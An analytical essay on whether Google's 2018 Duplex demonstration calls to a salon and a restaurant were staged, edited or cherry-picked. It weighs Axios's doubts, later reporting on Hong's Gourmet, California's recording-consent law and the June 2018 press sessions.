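# Were Google's 2018 Duplex demo calls staged? Axios's questions and what became of them

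## What Google played on stage, and what "staged" could mean

Google Duplex is a system that phones businesses on a user's behalf and speaks in a voice that passes for human. Google announced it on 8 May 2018 at I/O, its yearly conference for software developers, where chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of one call to a hair salon and one to a restaurant. Neither person who answered seemed to notice that the caller was a machine. Nine days later, the news site Axios questioned the demonstration in *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018). Axios wrote that Google might have built what it showed or "partially staged" the demonstration, and that the company would not answer the questions that could have settled the matter.

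"Staged" could mean several things, some more serious than others. Google's claim would have been false if an actor had played the salon's receptionist, but still true if Google had played the best call out of a hundred. Distinguishing these possibilities depends on exactly what the audience heard and what Google claimed about it.

### The two calls

Pichai first described a user asking the Google Assistant, the company's voice-operated helper, to book a haircut on Tuesday between 10 and noon. The Assistant then makes the call in the background. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the keynote, he told the audience they would hear the Assistant "actually calling a real salon to schedule an appointment for you". When the recording ended, he added, "That was a real call you just heard."

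A woman at the salon answers and asks how she can help. The Duplex voice, also female, asks for a women's haircut "for a client" and, after an "um", says it is looking for something on 3 May. The employee asks for a second, and the voice replies "mm-hmm". The South China Morning Post reported that the crowd of 7,000 laughed at this reply. Phillip Tracy transcribed the exchange that followed in *Google introduces ‘Duplex’ AI that makes calls, reserves appointments*. The voice asks for 12 p.m., but the closest opening is 1:15. The voice then asks about times between 10 and 12. The employee says that depends on the service, and the voice answers, "Just a women's haircut for now." Digital Trends' *Meet Google Duplex, AI that sounds human* describes the call ending with a 10 a.m. appointment for a customer named Lisa.

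Pichai described a request for a Tuesday, but the request in the recording was for 3 May, which fell on a Thursday in 2018 and a Wednesday in 2017. The Tuesday was a detail added in presenting an existing recording. The mismatch contradicts nothing that Google claimed, but it does show that the segment was put together for the stage.

Pichai picked the restaurant call because it went "a bit differently than expected". The World Economic Forum's *Google’s AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018) reproduces it line by line. A male voice asks for a table on Wednesday the 7th, and the woman who answers takes this for a party of seven. The voice corrects her and says there are four people. She asks whether they want to come today, and the voice repeats the day and adds a time, 6 p.m. She explains that the restaurant only takes reservations for five or more, so a party of four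 can just turn up. The voice asks how long the wait usually is. She asks which day, the voice says "next Wednesday" and repeats the date, and she says it won't be too busy. The voice says, "Oooh, I gotcha. Thanks," and the call ends without a booking. Pichai said, "Again that was a real call," and praised the system for asking about the wait.

The last Wednesday the 7th before the keynote was in March 2018, so if the call was genuine, the recording was at least two months old. A few days before I/O, Google invited a CNET reporter to its campus and played another recording, a 51-second call booking dinner for two on Friday 3 November, a date that points to 2017. The reporter asked for a live demonstration, but Google declined. The article, which CBS News republished as *Google's Duplex could make Assistant the most lifelike AI yet*, says, "We have to take the company's word for it." At the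 keynote, Google's staff demonstrated the Assistant live on a smart display and a phone, but played only recordings of Duplex.

### What Google put in writing

The same day, two of the system's engineers, Leviathan and Matias (2018), published a longer account, *Google Duplex*. It included the salon call, the restaurant call and several others, and described them all as "conversations between a fully automatic computer system and real businesses". Google should be held to this description because it is more exact than anything Pichai said on stage, where "a real call" could describe almost any telephone conversation.

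The engineers also wrote that Duplex "cannot carry out general conversations." It worked only in closed domains, meaning narrow kinds of conversation, such as booking a table, for which Google had specially trained it. They said Duplex completed "the majority of its tasks" without human involvement, so some calls needed a person, although by Google's account the ones on display did not.

Google's other announcements that day were even more cautious and did not present a finished product. Scott Huffman (2018) said in *The future of the Google Assistant* that testing with users would start in the summer. *Solving problems with AI for everyone*, Google's general post about the conference, said the Assistant would help with phone calls "someday soon" and added that "it's still early". After the criticism began, a Google spokeswoman called the recordings "an early technology demo" in a statement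 that Digital Trends printed.

### How Duplex worked

A Duplex call ran in a loop. Speech recognition software turned the sound on the line into text. The system then used a neural network to produce a written reply from that text, features of the audio, the conversation history and details of the task (the service wanted, the time of day). Speech synthesis read the reply aloud.

The network was recurrent, a type suited to material that unfolds over time. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex’s Chatter Is Not Quite Human* that such a network analyses 10 or 20 milliseconds of signal at a time and carries the result into the next step, so information accumulates during the conversation. Bookings require this because "OK for 4" may refer to four people or four o'clock, and the clue may lie several sentences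 back. Google trained the network on anonymised phone conversations, with a separate understanding model for each task.

Much of what made Duplex sound human was its voice and timing. Google combined two methods of speech synthesis, one that joins stored units of sound and one that generates speech with neural networks. It added hesitations such as "um" and "uh" where the joined units differed widely or where the system needed a moment to process, which could make a rough join or a delay sound like thought. Larry Greenemeier of Scientific American still heard a clear mismatch between "10 A.M." and "12 P.M." in the salon call. After a simple "hello?", when people expect an instant answer, Duplex could skip the main network and respond in under a tenth of a second with a rougher guess. After a complicated sentence, Google sometimes slowed the reply down because a short delay sounded more natural.

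Human operators were involved in Duplex calls in two ways. Duplex monitored its own calls, and when it detected a task it could not complete, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment, it signalled to an operator who could finish the job. Operators also supervised calls live while Google was training the system in a new domain. They could, Leviathan and Matias wrote, "affect the behavior of the system in real time as needed", and they continued until the calls were good enough for the supervision to stop.

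### Five things to suspect

Google's written sentence makes two checkable claims about each recording: that the call reached a real business, and that a computer system did the caller's part without human help. The presentation also encouraged the audience to believe, though Google did not say so, that the person who answered had no warning, that the recording was complete, and that Duplex usually performed this well. The five suspicions differ in which of these beliefs they cast doubt on.

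A *fabricated call* is a recording in which no real business, or no working system, was on the line. Each would make a different part of Google's sentence false. If a Google employee had played the receptionist while Duplex made the call, "real businesses" would be a lie, but the recording might still show software holding a conversation. If a voice actor had phoned a real salon instead, Google would have had no working system to announce.

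In a *prearranged call*, the business is real, but Google has told or coached the employees there beforehand. Both written claims would still be true of such a call. In the comments on Language Log's *World disfluencies*, eight days after the keynote, a reader said the salon employee seemed to be going out of her way not to trip the machine up. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that Google's engineers had not said whether the people on the line were prepared, so a semi-scripted call would be "misleading but not literally false". He added that he would be surprised if the samples were not genuine.

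Coaching the receptionist would have made the demo misleading, because it would have removed the difficulties that Google said Duplex could handle. Leviathan and Matias listed them: people correct themselves mid-sentence, leave words out, and talk faster and less clearly to each other than to a machine. A receptionist who knows a machine is calling can speak slowly and stick to one point at a time, so even a call to a real business would not be a real test of Duplex.

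In a milder form of staging, Google might have asked a salon's owner for permission without the employee at the desk knowing. It had a reason to ask, since some American states forbid recording a conversation without the consent of both sides, as Digital Trends pointed out. Such a recording would keep nearly all its value as evidence, because a call counts as prearranged only if the person who answered the phone had been warned.

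Only fabricated or prearranged calls would count as staged, because Google would have set up the other end of the conversation or invented one of the parties. The other three suspicions do not involve staging, though one of them, if true, would still make Google's sentence false.

That one is the *operator-assisted call*, which a human employee placed, steered or took over. The business is real and its staff suspect nothing, but "fully automatic" is untrue. This is also the most plausible way for the claim to be false, since Google had described how operators could intervene in the same post. If an operator had steered Duplex towards the question about waiting times, the voice would still have been synthetic and would not have revealed the intervention. Even a complete handover can go unnoticed. At a press demonstration that June, the journalist Lauren Goode played a restaurant employee and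 confused Duplex with questions about allergies and high chairs. According to the account that John Gruber (2018) quoted, a human finished the call, and Goode had to ask whether that voice was human.

The boundaries of the "operator-assisted" category are unclear. An operator who listened to the whole call without intervening did not assist it, although her presence would suggest that Google did not yet trust the system to work alone. A call in which an employee did all the talking would be entirely operator-assisted, and also fabricated if Google played the recording as an example of Duplex.

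An *edited call* is a real call from which Google cut or altered something before playing it. In the mildest case, a receptionist answers with the name of her salon and Google removes the name. Bloomberg later reported something close to this, according to PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?*. Both written claims remain true after such a cut, and the recording still shows accurately what Duplex did, because Duplex had not yet spoken. But a seamless cut misleads listeners about how the call began, whereas a bleep would have shown that something was missing. Axios found the nameless greetings suspicious for this reason.

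Other cuts would matter far more. Google was boasting partly about Duplex's timing, and trimming three seconds of silence before a reply would make a halting system sound fluent without changing a word. Removing an exchange in which Duplex misheard the date would be worse. An edit is innocent only if the missing audio would not have changed a listener's opinion of the system, and only someone with the original recording can check that.

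Last, a *selected call* is a real call that Google chose from many because it went well. Liberman, who had worked on speech synthesis in industry, had "no doubt" that Google had done this ("I've been there"), and the World Economic Forum article called the conversations "likely cherry-picked". Such selection is consistent with everything Google said and weakens only the impression that Duplex usually performed this well. *Google Duplex Call* (2018), an article on the trade site Voicebot, said that the restaurant call might have been typical or might have been one success among 100 failures.

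It is impossible to tell from the recordings which of those possibilities is true. If Duplex had succeeded in only one call out of every hundred, 300 independent attempts would still have had about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one good recording (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A system that succeeded four times in five would very probably have produced an equally good one within the first few tries. The best of a hundred real calls shows that Duplex could do the task at least once, which was news in 2018, but sets almost no lower limit on its success rate.

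A live call on stage would have ruled out editing and made it much harder to select a good call, but it could still have involved a coached receptionist or a hidden human operator. Google played recordings and gave no success rate. Pichai came closest when he said the company had "many of these examples", but he did not say out of how many calls.

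## Axios's reasons for doubt, one by one

The first doubts were about the lack of a live call. On 11 May, three days after the keynote, Gruber (2018), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, asked why Google had only played recordings and whether anyone at the conference had been able to talk to Duplex afterwards. He thought it "totally credible" that Google would be the first to build such a system, but he asked how anyone could distinguish what Google had shown from a fraud. He wrote, "It feels like a con." Three days later he added that Google had a habit of announcing that things were imminent, only for them not to appear. His example was a photo-editing feature from the year before, which the press had expected "soon".

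The technology writer Daniel Miessler (2018), in *John Gruber Wrong About the Duplex Demo*, replied that using a recording was a sensible precaution. He argued that time on stage is short, and that on a live call the salon might not pick up, the line might be bad, or the conversation might go somewhere the system couldn't follow. He called even a 5 per cent chance of such a failure a "massive risk", because one bad call could destroy the reputation of a product that was already useful.

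Google's own figures later made the risk look larger than that. In June, Gruber reported, the company said Duplex made four out of five bookings without an operator's help, so a live call on stage might have had a one in five chance of needing an operator. That is a good reason not to phone a salon in front of 7,000 people, but a poor one for not letting a few reporters try Duplex in a back room, where a failed call would have mattered little. Gruber had asked about that too. Miessler admitted that his defence assumed Google was telling the truth about being close to a product, and said the speed of the release would show whether it was. The first limited release, to some owners of Google's Pixel phones in four American cities, came that November, according to Voicebot's *Video Shows Google Duplex Making a Real Restaurant Reservation* (2018).

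Google's choice to play recordings is weak evidence of either caution or dishonesty, since both would have led it to prefer a recording. The Axios article of 17 May instead examined the content of the recordings.

### The article and the exchange with Google

The day after the keynote, Axios' *Google's AI is the talk of its big I/O conference* (2018) said it would be "an impressive feat" if Google could do what it had demonstrated even part of the time, but that many questions remained about how far the company had got. Eight days later, Dan Primack gave three reasons for suspicion on the same site.

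Primack's first reason was that neither employee named the business when answering the phone. The woman at the salon says, "Hello, how can I help you?" and the woman at the restaurant says, "Hi, may I help you?" Axios then phoned more than two dozen hair salons and restaurants, some of them in Google's home town of Mountain View, and every one gave its name immediately. The recordings also seemed to have no background noise, such as hair dryers or clattering plates. Axios had heard such noise in most of its own calls, "but not in all". Finally, neither employee asked for a phone number or other contact details.

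Axios took these points to Google and asked for the names of the salon and the restaurant, to check that they existed and that nobody had planned the calls in advance. It offered to guarantee in writing that it would not publish the names. A Google spokeswoman refused. Axios then asked whether Google had edited either call, "even perhaps just cutting the second or two when the business identifies itself", or made any other edits. The spokeswoman declined to comment but said she would check and get back to Axios, and she didn't. Axios wrote again, copying in a second member of Google's communications team. She answered that she would get right back to them. The article appeared more than a day after that reply.

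Primack did not conclude that Google had faked anything. He wrote that Google might well have built the assistant, that it might be close but "not quite there yet", that the demo might have been partially staged, or that the explanation might be "something else entirely". He complained that Google had told developers and investors about something remarkable, raising its profile and value, and then would not supply basic evidence for it.

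SiliconANGLE (2018) retold the story less carefully. It wrote that Axios "came to the conclusion that some subterfuge was afoot". It also reported that Axios heard noise when it called local businesses, without mentioning the exceptions.

Axios's questions to Google covered fabricated, prearranged and edited calls. The article doesn't mention asking whether a human operator had helped Duplex, or how many calls Google had recorded before choosing these two. Its three observations couldn't have revealed an operator, because they all concern the person who answered the phone. Axios's case therefore didn't address the most likely way for Google's phrase "fully automatic" to be false, which was that a human had helped.

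### The missing names

The greetings are the best of Axios's three reasons. People on the telephone can't see each other, and the paper *Identification and recognition in telephone conversation openings* describes a step near the start of calls, uncommon in face-to-face talk, in which the two sides identify or recognise each other. Businesses have a further reason to identify themselves, because callers want to know whether they have dialled the right number.

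Axios didn't estimate how unusual two nameless greetings would be, but its sample allows a rough calculation. If a share *p* of businesses answer the phone without giving their name, the chance that 24 businesses in a row all give it is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.117, which is called the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate. Even at that bound, the chance that two independent calls would both open without a name is 0.117², or about 1.4 per cent.

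That is the chance of hearing two nameless greetings if Google phoned two ordinary businesses without warning and played the recordings whole, not the chance that the calls were real. If Google had phoned two real businesses and cut out their names, the audience would certainly have heard two nameless greetings. Staged calls might not have produced them, because an actor could easily have invented a name for the salon, and a coached receptionist at a real salon would probably have given its name out of habit unless told not to. So Axios's test calls are strong evidence against unedited recordings, but they support real calls with the names cut out at least as well as staged ones.

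Trimming was also the simpler explanation. It takes seconds, and Google had an obvious motive to spare two small businesses a flood of curious callers. A reader commenting on *Basic Questions About Google Duplex* (Tsai, 2018), a round-up of the dispute, thought it "pretty obvious" that Google had done this, and that lying outright about the calls would have been a bad idea for the company. Bloomberg later reported edits to hide the names, which also supports this explanation.

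The 1.4 per cent figure deserves only limited trust, however, because Axios did not say how it had picked the businesses it phoned, and they may not have resembled the ones Google called. Pichai had presented Duplex as a way to reach small businesses without an online booking system, which he said made up 60 per cent of small businesses. A small shop where the owner picks up between customers may well answer more casually than the average salon. If one in three such shops answered without a name, two in a row would do so one time in nine, too often to be very suspicious.

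The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the two calls for the way they began. Google did choose them, probably from a large number, and if it wanted to keep the businesses anonymous, it might have looked for recordings in which nobody said the name. At a rate of 12 per cent, a hundred calls would include about a dozen such recordings. Selection could explain both greetings even if neither recording was cut.

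### Quiet lines and missing phone numbers

The lack of background noise is much weaker evidence, mainly because Axios itself found quiet businesses. It didn't say how many, so nobody can work out how surprising two quiet calls would be.

Google may also have ended up with quiet recordings by choosing Duplex's best calls. Leviathan and Matias had written that phone calls "often have loud background noises", which make speech harder for software to recognise, so Duplex should have done better on quiet lines. An engineer might also have filtered the sound before playing it in an amphitheatre. That edit would have been somewhat misleading, because it would have hidden how hard the original was to understand. A voice actor in an office would also sound quiet, as would a coached employee who had taken the call in a back room.

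The missing contact details are weak evidence that the restaurant call was staged. As Nick Heer pointed out in Pixel Envy's *Basic Questions About Google Duplex*, the restaurant told Duplex that it took no reservations for a party of that size, so it had no booking to attach a phone number to. Android Authority's *Were those Google Duplex AI calls edited or faked?* (2018) missed this when it repeated Axios's point and described employees failing to ask for contact details "when confirming appointments", although only the salon confirmed one.

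The salon asked for a name, and Heer said that on the rare occasions he booked a haircut, nobody asked him for more than that. Gruber (2018), in *Linked List*, was less satisfied, noting that the salon took only a first name and did not check whether the client wanted a particular stylist. An employee who knew that no client was coming would have had little reason to ask for a phone number, so the lack of that question is slight evidence of a prearranged or fabricated call. Editing could also explain it, but only if Google had cut part of the conversation itself and not just the greeting.

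It is hard to judge how odd the omission was. When a VentureBeat reporter tried Duplex that November, the hostess at Cafe Prague in San Francisco booked a table for two under the name "Anna" without asking for a surname or phone number. As Voicebot pointed out, she was a willing participant in the test, so her call is weak evidence of what she would have asked a stranger.

### Cieplinski's coached salon

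On the day the Axios article appeared, the blogger Joe Cieplinski (2018) gave the clearest version of the theory that the call was prearranged, in *All Demos are Lies*. He guessed that Google had made a real phone call "to someone who had been prepped to follow a very specific script". He thought the salon could have been real, since Google could easily have called ahead and arranged for someone there to answer in a certain way. He called this more a "contrived circumstance" than a complete fake, and was sure that Duplex would "go off the rails fast" if it called a salon in his part of Manhattan.

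Cieplinski presented this as a guess and gave no evidence about the calls themselves. He had a low opinion of demos, with good reason. Gizmodo's *Pretty Much All Tech Demos Are Fake as Hell* recalled that Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984 using a more powerful machine than the one it was about to sell, because the retail model could not produce the speech Steve Jobs wanted. SlashGear's *Google Is Suspiciously Quiet About Its Incredible Duplex AI Demo* described the first iPhone presentation in 2007, where Apple set every phone to display full signal strength and quietly switched between prototypes because no single one could complete all the tasks without crashing.

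These precedents don't quite match Cieplinski's guess, though. In both cases, Apple helped a weak machine get through its demo. The closest equivalent for Duplex would be a hidden operator or a trimmed pause, not a receptionist with a script. Gizmodo also saw a difference in what the companies had claimed, because Pichai "specifically said it was real" on stage.

The restaurant call also fits poorly with Cieplinski's doubts. The employee hears "the 7th" as a party of seven and then loses track of the day. The reader who commented on Tsai's round-up thought the mumbling and misunderstandings did not sound staged. A restaurant worker would have needed some acting skill to do that from a script. But Pichai had chosen this call because it went wrong, and someone staging a call might have wanted this kind of confusion. Cieplinski had the salon call in mind, which runs more smoothly and would have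 been easier to coach.

### Why Google might not have answered

SlashGear called Google's refusal to say how much of the demo was real "arguably, more of an issue than the staging itself". Google would certainly have kept quiet if it had invented the calls, but it could also have had other reasons for doing so.

Privacy is the obvious explanation for Google not naming the businesses, but Axios's offer of written confidentiality weakens it. Privacy could still be the reason if Google had promised the businesses not to tell anyone who they were, because a journalist's guarantee would not have released the company from that promise. But privacy cannot explain Google's silence about editing, since the company could have said "we cut the names" without identifying anybody.

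Fear of the law explains both silences better. California requires everyone on a call to consent before it is recorded, and Google knew that this could be a problem for Duplex. *Google Duplex Won't Be Available in These 12 States at Launch* (2018), published the day after the keynote, reported that a Google employee did not expect users in California and 11 other states with such laws to get the service at first. Calling from outside California would not have avoided the problem if the businesses were in the state. The lawyers Sager and Wickers (2006), in *California Supreme Court Applies Electronic-Recording Statute*, describe a ruling against the brokerage Salomon Smith Barney, which had secretly recorded calls from its Atlanta office to clients in California. Georgia law allowed the recordings, but the court still ordered the firm to stop.

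Neither call played on stage includes a request for consent to record. Android Authority, following Vanity Fair, noted that Google would have broken the law if it had recorded an employee in California without asking. Google could have avoided this by having its own staff pose as the salon or restaurant worker, which would make the call fabricated. But it could also have asked for consent and cut the request from the recording, gotten the owner's permission in advance, or called businesses in states where only the caller's consent is needed.

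By 18 May Gruber was considering the possibility that the calls were genuine, but that Google had recorded them without consent and was refusing to answer questions because the truth would be embarrassing. If so, even the question about edits was risky to answer, because saying that it had removed only the names would have confirmed that nobody had asked the employees for permission during the call.

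Gruber still distrusted the presentation. The Mac Observer's *On Getting to the Bottom of Google Duplex* quoted a follow-up in which he suspected that "the current state of Duplex is less than what Sundar Pichai implied on stage". That is a milder charge than a con, and a real but carefully selected call would be enough to justify it. In a passage that Tsai added to his round-up in June, Gruber puzzled over Pichai's promise of an experimental release within weeks. He could not see why Pichai would say that unless Duplex already worked about as well as the recordings suggested. But if it did, he could not see why Google had not invited a single reporter to watch it make a call.

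## What later came out about the recordings

By 17 May, the day the Axios article appeared, readers of Gruber's blog had found a way to investigate the calls without answers from Google. Leviathan and Matias's post announcing Duplex ended with a photo of two Google engineers at a restaurant table. The caption said Duplex had booked the meal by phone. Gruber reasoned that if someone could identify the restaurant, a reporter could ask the staff whether Google had warned them about the call.

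### Hong's Gourmet

Google had cropped the photo tightly, but it showed Chinese food, a distinctive bench and wall colour, and a large picture above the engineers' heads. Gruber asked his Twitter followers if they recognised the place. Twenty-two minutes later, a reader called Jay P identified it as Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, California, about 20 minutes' drive from Google. A photo on the review site Yelp showed the same bench, wall and picture. In Google's photo, the glass over the picture reflected the sign of Masu Sushi, the restaurant next door. The reflected sign read normally because Google had flipped the image left to right.

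Jack Morse of the news site Mashable then phoned Hong's. A woman answered and passed him to a man named Victor, who agreed that Google's AI had made the reservation. Morse asked whether Google had told him about the test in advance. In the passage that Gruber quoted, Victor replied, "no, of course no." When Morse asked him to confirm again that Duplex had called, Victor seemed nervous, said he had to go and hung up. PhoneArena also phoned Victor, who confirmed the booking again and said Google had told him it would keep the restaurant's name private.

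Victor's account is the only known testimony from a business that Duplex phoned for the May announcement. It favours Google, but it is weak evidence. Neither reporter established that Victor had taken the call himself, and Duplex was designed to sound like a person, so someone must have told him that the caller was a machine. That could have been Google or Morse, who explained the story before asking his questions.

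PhoneArena did not report when Google made its promise about the name. A promise made after the call, perhaps when the engineers came in to eat, would fit Victor's denial, but an earlier one would mean that he had some warning and that the call may have been prearranged. Either way, Google may have promised the salon and the other restaurant the same thing, which would be an innocent reason for refusing to name them to Axios.

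### The wrong restaurant

The restaurant call played at I/O cannot have booked the engineers' dinner at Hong's, because it ended without a booking. The restaurant on the call took none for fewer than five people, as Skift's *Google Sees Robotic Restaurant Reservations in Our Future* (2018) reported the day after the keynote. Several news sites nevertheless treated Hong's as the restaurant in that call. PhoneArena called it "the restaurant in the Duplex demo", and Mashable presented Victor's answer as a reply to Axios's question about staging.

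Google's post also presented the two calls separately. Leviathan and Matias put a recording labelled "Duplex calling a restaurant" near the top and another labelled "Duplex calling to book the above meal" under the photo. Gruber pointed out the mistake the same day, but in a long footnote mostly about Mashable taking credit for his readers' work. SiliconANGLE's *Google loses some prestige over its suspect Duplex AI demo* (2018) made a different mistake. It listed Victor's answer among the reasons to think Google had been "less than forthcoming" about its performance, although a restaurant's lack of warning is evidence against staging.

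Duplex could have phoned Hong's twice, once for the call on stage and once to book the dinner, but nobody has shown that it did. The photo gives a slight reason to doubt that there was a second call. It shows only two diners, and a restaurant with a minimum of five would not have booked the engineers a table unless others were eating with them outside the frame.

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the salon either, so no reporter is known to have spoken to anyone on the other end of the two calls that Pichai played. The booking at Hong's is only indirect evidence that those calls were real. If Duplex could book a dinner with staff who had no warning, Google had less need to fake a similar call. Victor also had no way of knowing whether a Google operator had helped Duplex, so his answers don't help verify the claim that the system was "fully automatic".

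### One anonymous source on editing

On 17 May, Google's executives gave employees their first full demonstration of Duplex at the company's weekly staff meeting. Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* described the meeting, citing anonymous sources, one of whom said Google had edited "some of the recordings" to protect the identity of the businesses. A Google spokesman declined to comment.

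Other sites soon described the editing in more specific terms than Bloomberg's source had. Li (2018), in *Google demoed Duplex to all its employees w/ Assistant & recording disclosures*, credited Bloomberg with reporting that Google had edited the recordings it shared at I/O. PhoneArena wrote that the edits hid the names of the salon and the restaurant. Bloomberg's source had not specified which recordings Google edited or what it removed. Both sites may well be right, since cutting the names is the obvious way to hide a business's identity.

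Google appears never to have confirmed the edits on the record. The anonymous account is still believable, because it explains why the greetings that puzzled Axios included no business name, and Bloomberg's source seems to have been close enough to Google to know. But it was also the most harmless explanation available, so someone loyal to the company would have been glad to pass it on. It also leaves open whether Google made other cuts, such as shortening the pauses before Duplex replied.

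### Recording without consent

If nobody at Hong's knew about the call beforehand, Google may have broken California law by recording it. According to The Loop's *Playing detective, hunting down the truth about that Google Duplex restaurant*, it was more likely that Google had staged the call and recorded it with the restaurant's permission. Gruber thought the call was almost certainly real.

If the call was real, Google could still have asked for consent to record at the start without revealing that the caller was a machine, then cut the request from the recording. Victor said he had no advance notice, but did not say how the call began. Relying on permission from a restaurant's owner would have been riskier, since the law requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, which may include the employee who picks up.

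Section 632 of the California Penal Code, as printed in the *2024 California Code* (2024), makes it a crime to record a "confidential communication" unless all parties consent. The law is therefore also narrower than the ban on recording any call without consent that much of the press described. A first offence carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, up to a year in jail, or both. The section's last amendment took effect in January 2017, so the same wording applied when Google announced Duplex.

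In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), Justice Kennard wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that a conversation is confidential, whatever its content, if one party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. A call to book dinner could therefore be confidential even though the employee will write down the reservation and tell the waiters. The court rejected the view of some lower courts that a conversation was confidential only if a party reasonably expected its content to go no further. The case was about a woman who had secretly taped her husband's calls with his son, and in several of those calls the two men had only given directions or set a time to meet.

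The legal question about Hong's is whether a person answering a restaurant's phone would expect the customer to be recording. Most people probably wouldn't. Google could have replied that someone talking at a busy front desk expects to be overheard, and the statute makes an exception for that.

That defence might have failed if the restaurant used a cordless phone. As Kennard explained, a separate section covers any communication involving a cellular or cordless phone, whether or not it is confidential. In 2018 it was less clear that this section applied to the people on a call as well as to eavesdroppers. The California Supreme Court ruled in April 2021 that it did, according to Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*.

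This matters for the two calls on stage only if the businesses or Google's end of the calls were in California. Hong's is the only business whose address is known.

Google's answers about consent all concerned future calls. The day after the keynote, the company did not respond to a reporter's question about how it would get consent from the people Duplex called, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Rishi Chandra, a Google vice president, told Scientific American that the company wanted to be "very transparent" with restaurants about who was calling. The magazine also reported that Duplex would announce the recording in states that required it. Executives told staff the same thing at the meeting on 17 May.

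In June, Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service* quoted Scott Huffman, vice president of engineering for the Google Assistant, as saying the company would "follow the laws and standard industry practice around these things".

None of these statements covers the calls Google had already recorded. After the staff meeting, Bloomberg wrote that Google had "yet to say" whether the businesses in its demos knew they were talking to a bot or being recorded. Google does not seem to have answered since. Devin Coldewey of TechCrunch, in a passage that Gruber quoted, found the silence about recording frustrating because Pichai could have said on stage, in half a sentence, that Google was complying with the consent laws.

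### The press sessions in June

In late June, seven weeks after the keynote, Google let reporters talk to Duplex. It held one session at Thep Thai, a restaurant on Manhattan's Upper East Side, and another at Oren's Hummus Shop in Mountain View, near its headquarters. Pressman reported in *Data Sheet—Google’s Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* that the company had bought out both restaurants for a day.

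The reporters played the restaurant staff. In a passage Gruber quoted, Ron Amadeo wrote in Ars Technica that a Google employee went around the room asking for the booking time and party size, then typed the answers into a computer, and that the phone soon rang. In Mountain View each reporter had about a minute and a half, according to KQED's *Google's New Phone Assistant Sounds Eerily Human. Is That a Good Thing?*. Duplex now introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and said that it would record the call.

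Everyone who answered therefore knew that a machine was calling, as the staff might have in a prearranged call. But these reporters could say whatever they liked, and many tried to confuse Duplex, whereas a coached receptionist would have tried to help it. KQED's reporter talked over the voice and asked it to repeat itself, and it restated its request for a table for four. Popular Science's reporter told it it sounded a little weird and asked whether it was a human or a computer. Duplex said it was an automated service and carried on with the booking.

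One call nearly repeated the restaurant call from the keynote. In Engadget's *I took a phone call from the Google Assistant* (2018), Duplex asked for a table for four, and the reporter refused to take bookings for fewer than five people. The reporter expected Duplex to give up, but it replied, "Oh, OK. What's the wait time like then?" Pichai had praised exactly this response on stage, and Duplex gave it again in a live call with a reporter Google had not coached.

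This is better evidence for the restaurant recording than anything Victor said. But Google had had seven weeks since the keynote to improve the system, and could easily have guessed that a reporter would try the five-person rule from the most famous Duplex call. An operator might also have been guiding the reply, and nobody in the room could have checked. Operators certainly took over some calls, including Lauren Goode's. In New York, another reporter put on a thick accent, pretended to run a pizza parlour and asked whether the party would want the tiramisu, which had to be ordered ahead. Duplex said it had to call in its manager, and a person came on the line.

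Digital Trends called the New York session "heavily controlled". Google did not let the reporters record their calls and gave them its own video instead. Amadeo thought the video "perfectly representative" of what he had heard. But without independent recordings, nobody outside Google could compare the pauses before Duplex's replies with those in the May audio to help check whether silences had been trimmed.

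Google also did not demonstrate haircut bookings at these sessions, so the salon call from the keynote had no live equivalent there. The company said only that haircut bookings would come "later".

TechSpot's *Confirmed* nevertheless declared that Google had definitely not faked Duplex. Its writer had assumed that the voice in May was a human playing the assistant, and the live calls in June made that very hard to believe. The article also said there was "no set up on Google's part" because the calls came in on the restaurant's own phone. That went too far, since Google had hired the whole restaurant and entered every booking. The June calls also could not show that Google had played the May recordings in full, or that no operator had helped with them.

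Huffman's remarks at the sessions were slight evidence that Google had been phoning businesses without warning them. He said the earliest prototypes had sounded robotic and "we got a lot of hangups". He told KQED that restaurants were more likely to hang up on the robotic voice. Staff whom Google had coached would have stayed on the line. This is only Google's account, and it concerns earlier versions of the system, but it would be an unlikely detail to invent.

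Google also denied that the keynote demo was fake, according to the report by CNN's Heather Kelly that Gruber quoted. In the same report, Huffman conceded that the demo "maybe made it look a little too polished". Kelly wrote that he attributed this to Pichai's tendency to focus on Google's grand visions for the future.

Huffman's comment is the closest Google came to publicly admitting anything about the recordings, but it is vague. He could have meant that Google had picked unusually good calls, that it had edited them, or only that Pichai had made an experiment sound like a product. His explanation best fits the last reading, and so do his colleague Nick Fox's comments to Ars Technica that week. Fox called Duplex "somewhere between technology demo and product" and said it was "quite a long way from launch".

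## What the calls showed about passing for human

Even if Google had played both recordings in full and no operator had intervened in either call, the audience could have taken three different claims from them: that Duplex's voice sounded like a person's, that an employee with no reason for suspicion would take the caller for a person, and that software could handle an entire booking by itself. Each claim needs its own evidence, although a good recording seems to prove all three at once.

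The claim about the voice has the best support. At the press sessions in June 2018, reporters heard Duplex on a live phone line while trying to catch it out, and Pressman quoted Ron Amadeo's verdict that it "sounds real most of the time". Knowing that a machine was calling may have made them harder to impress. *AI Accurately Mimicking Humans* (2018), a blog post from the week after the keynote, says its writer thought he could sense an algorithm at work in Google's recordings, but wondered if he would have noticed anything if nobody had told him that a bot might be involved.

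There is much less evidence that the employees were fooled. Scientific American was right to include "apparently" when it wrote that Duplex had made its bookings "apparently fooling the people who took the calls". The only sign that Duplex fooled the two women is that they carried on as usual, and they might have done so even if they suspected a machine, since a booking is worth as much to a salon whoever makes it. Once Google began to announce that its calls were automated, nobody could tell from later calls how often people would have noticed on their own.

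### Why a booking call is not a Turing test

A week after the keynote, Feldman (2018) reported in *Did Google AI Just Pass the Turing Test?* that some listeners thought Duplex had "convincingly passed" the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the original version, a judge holds text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, without knowing which is which (*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, 2025).

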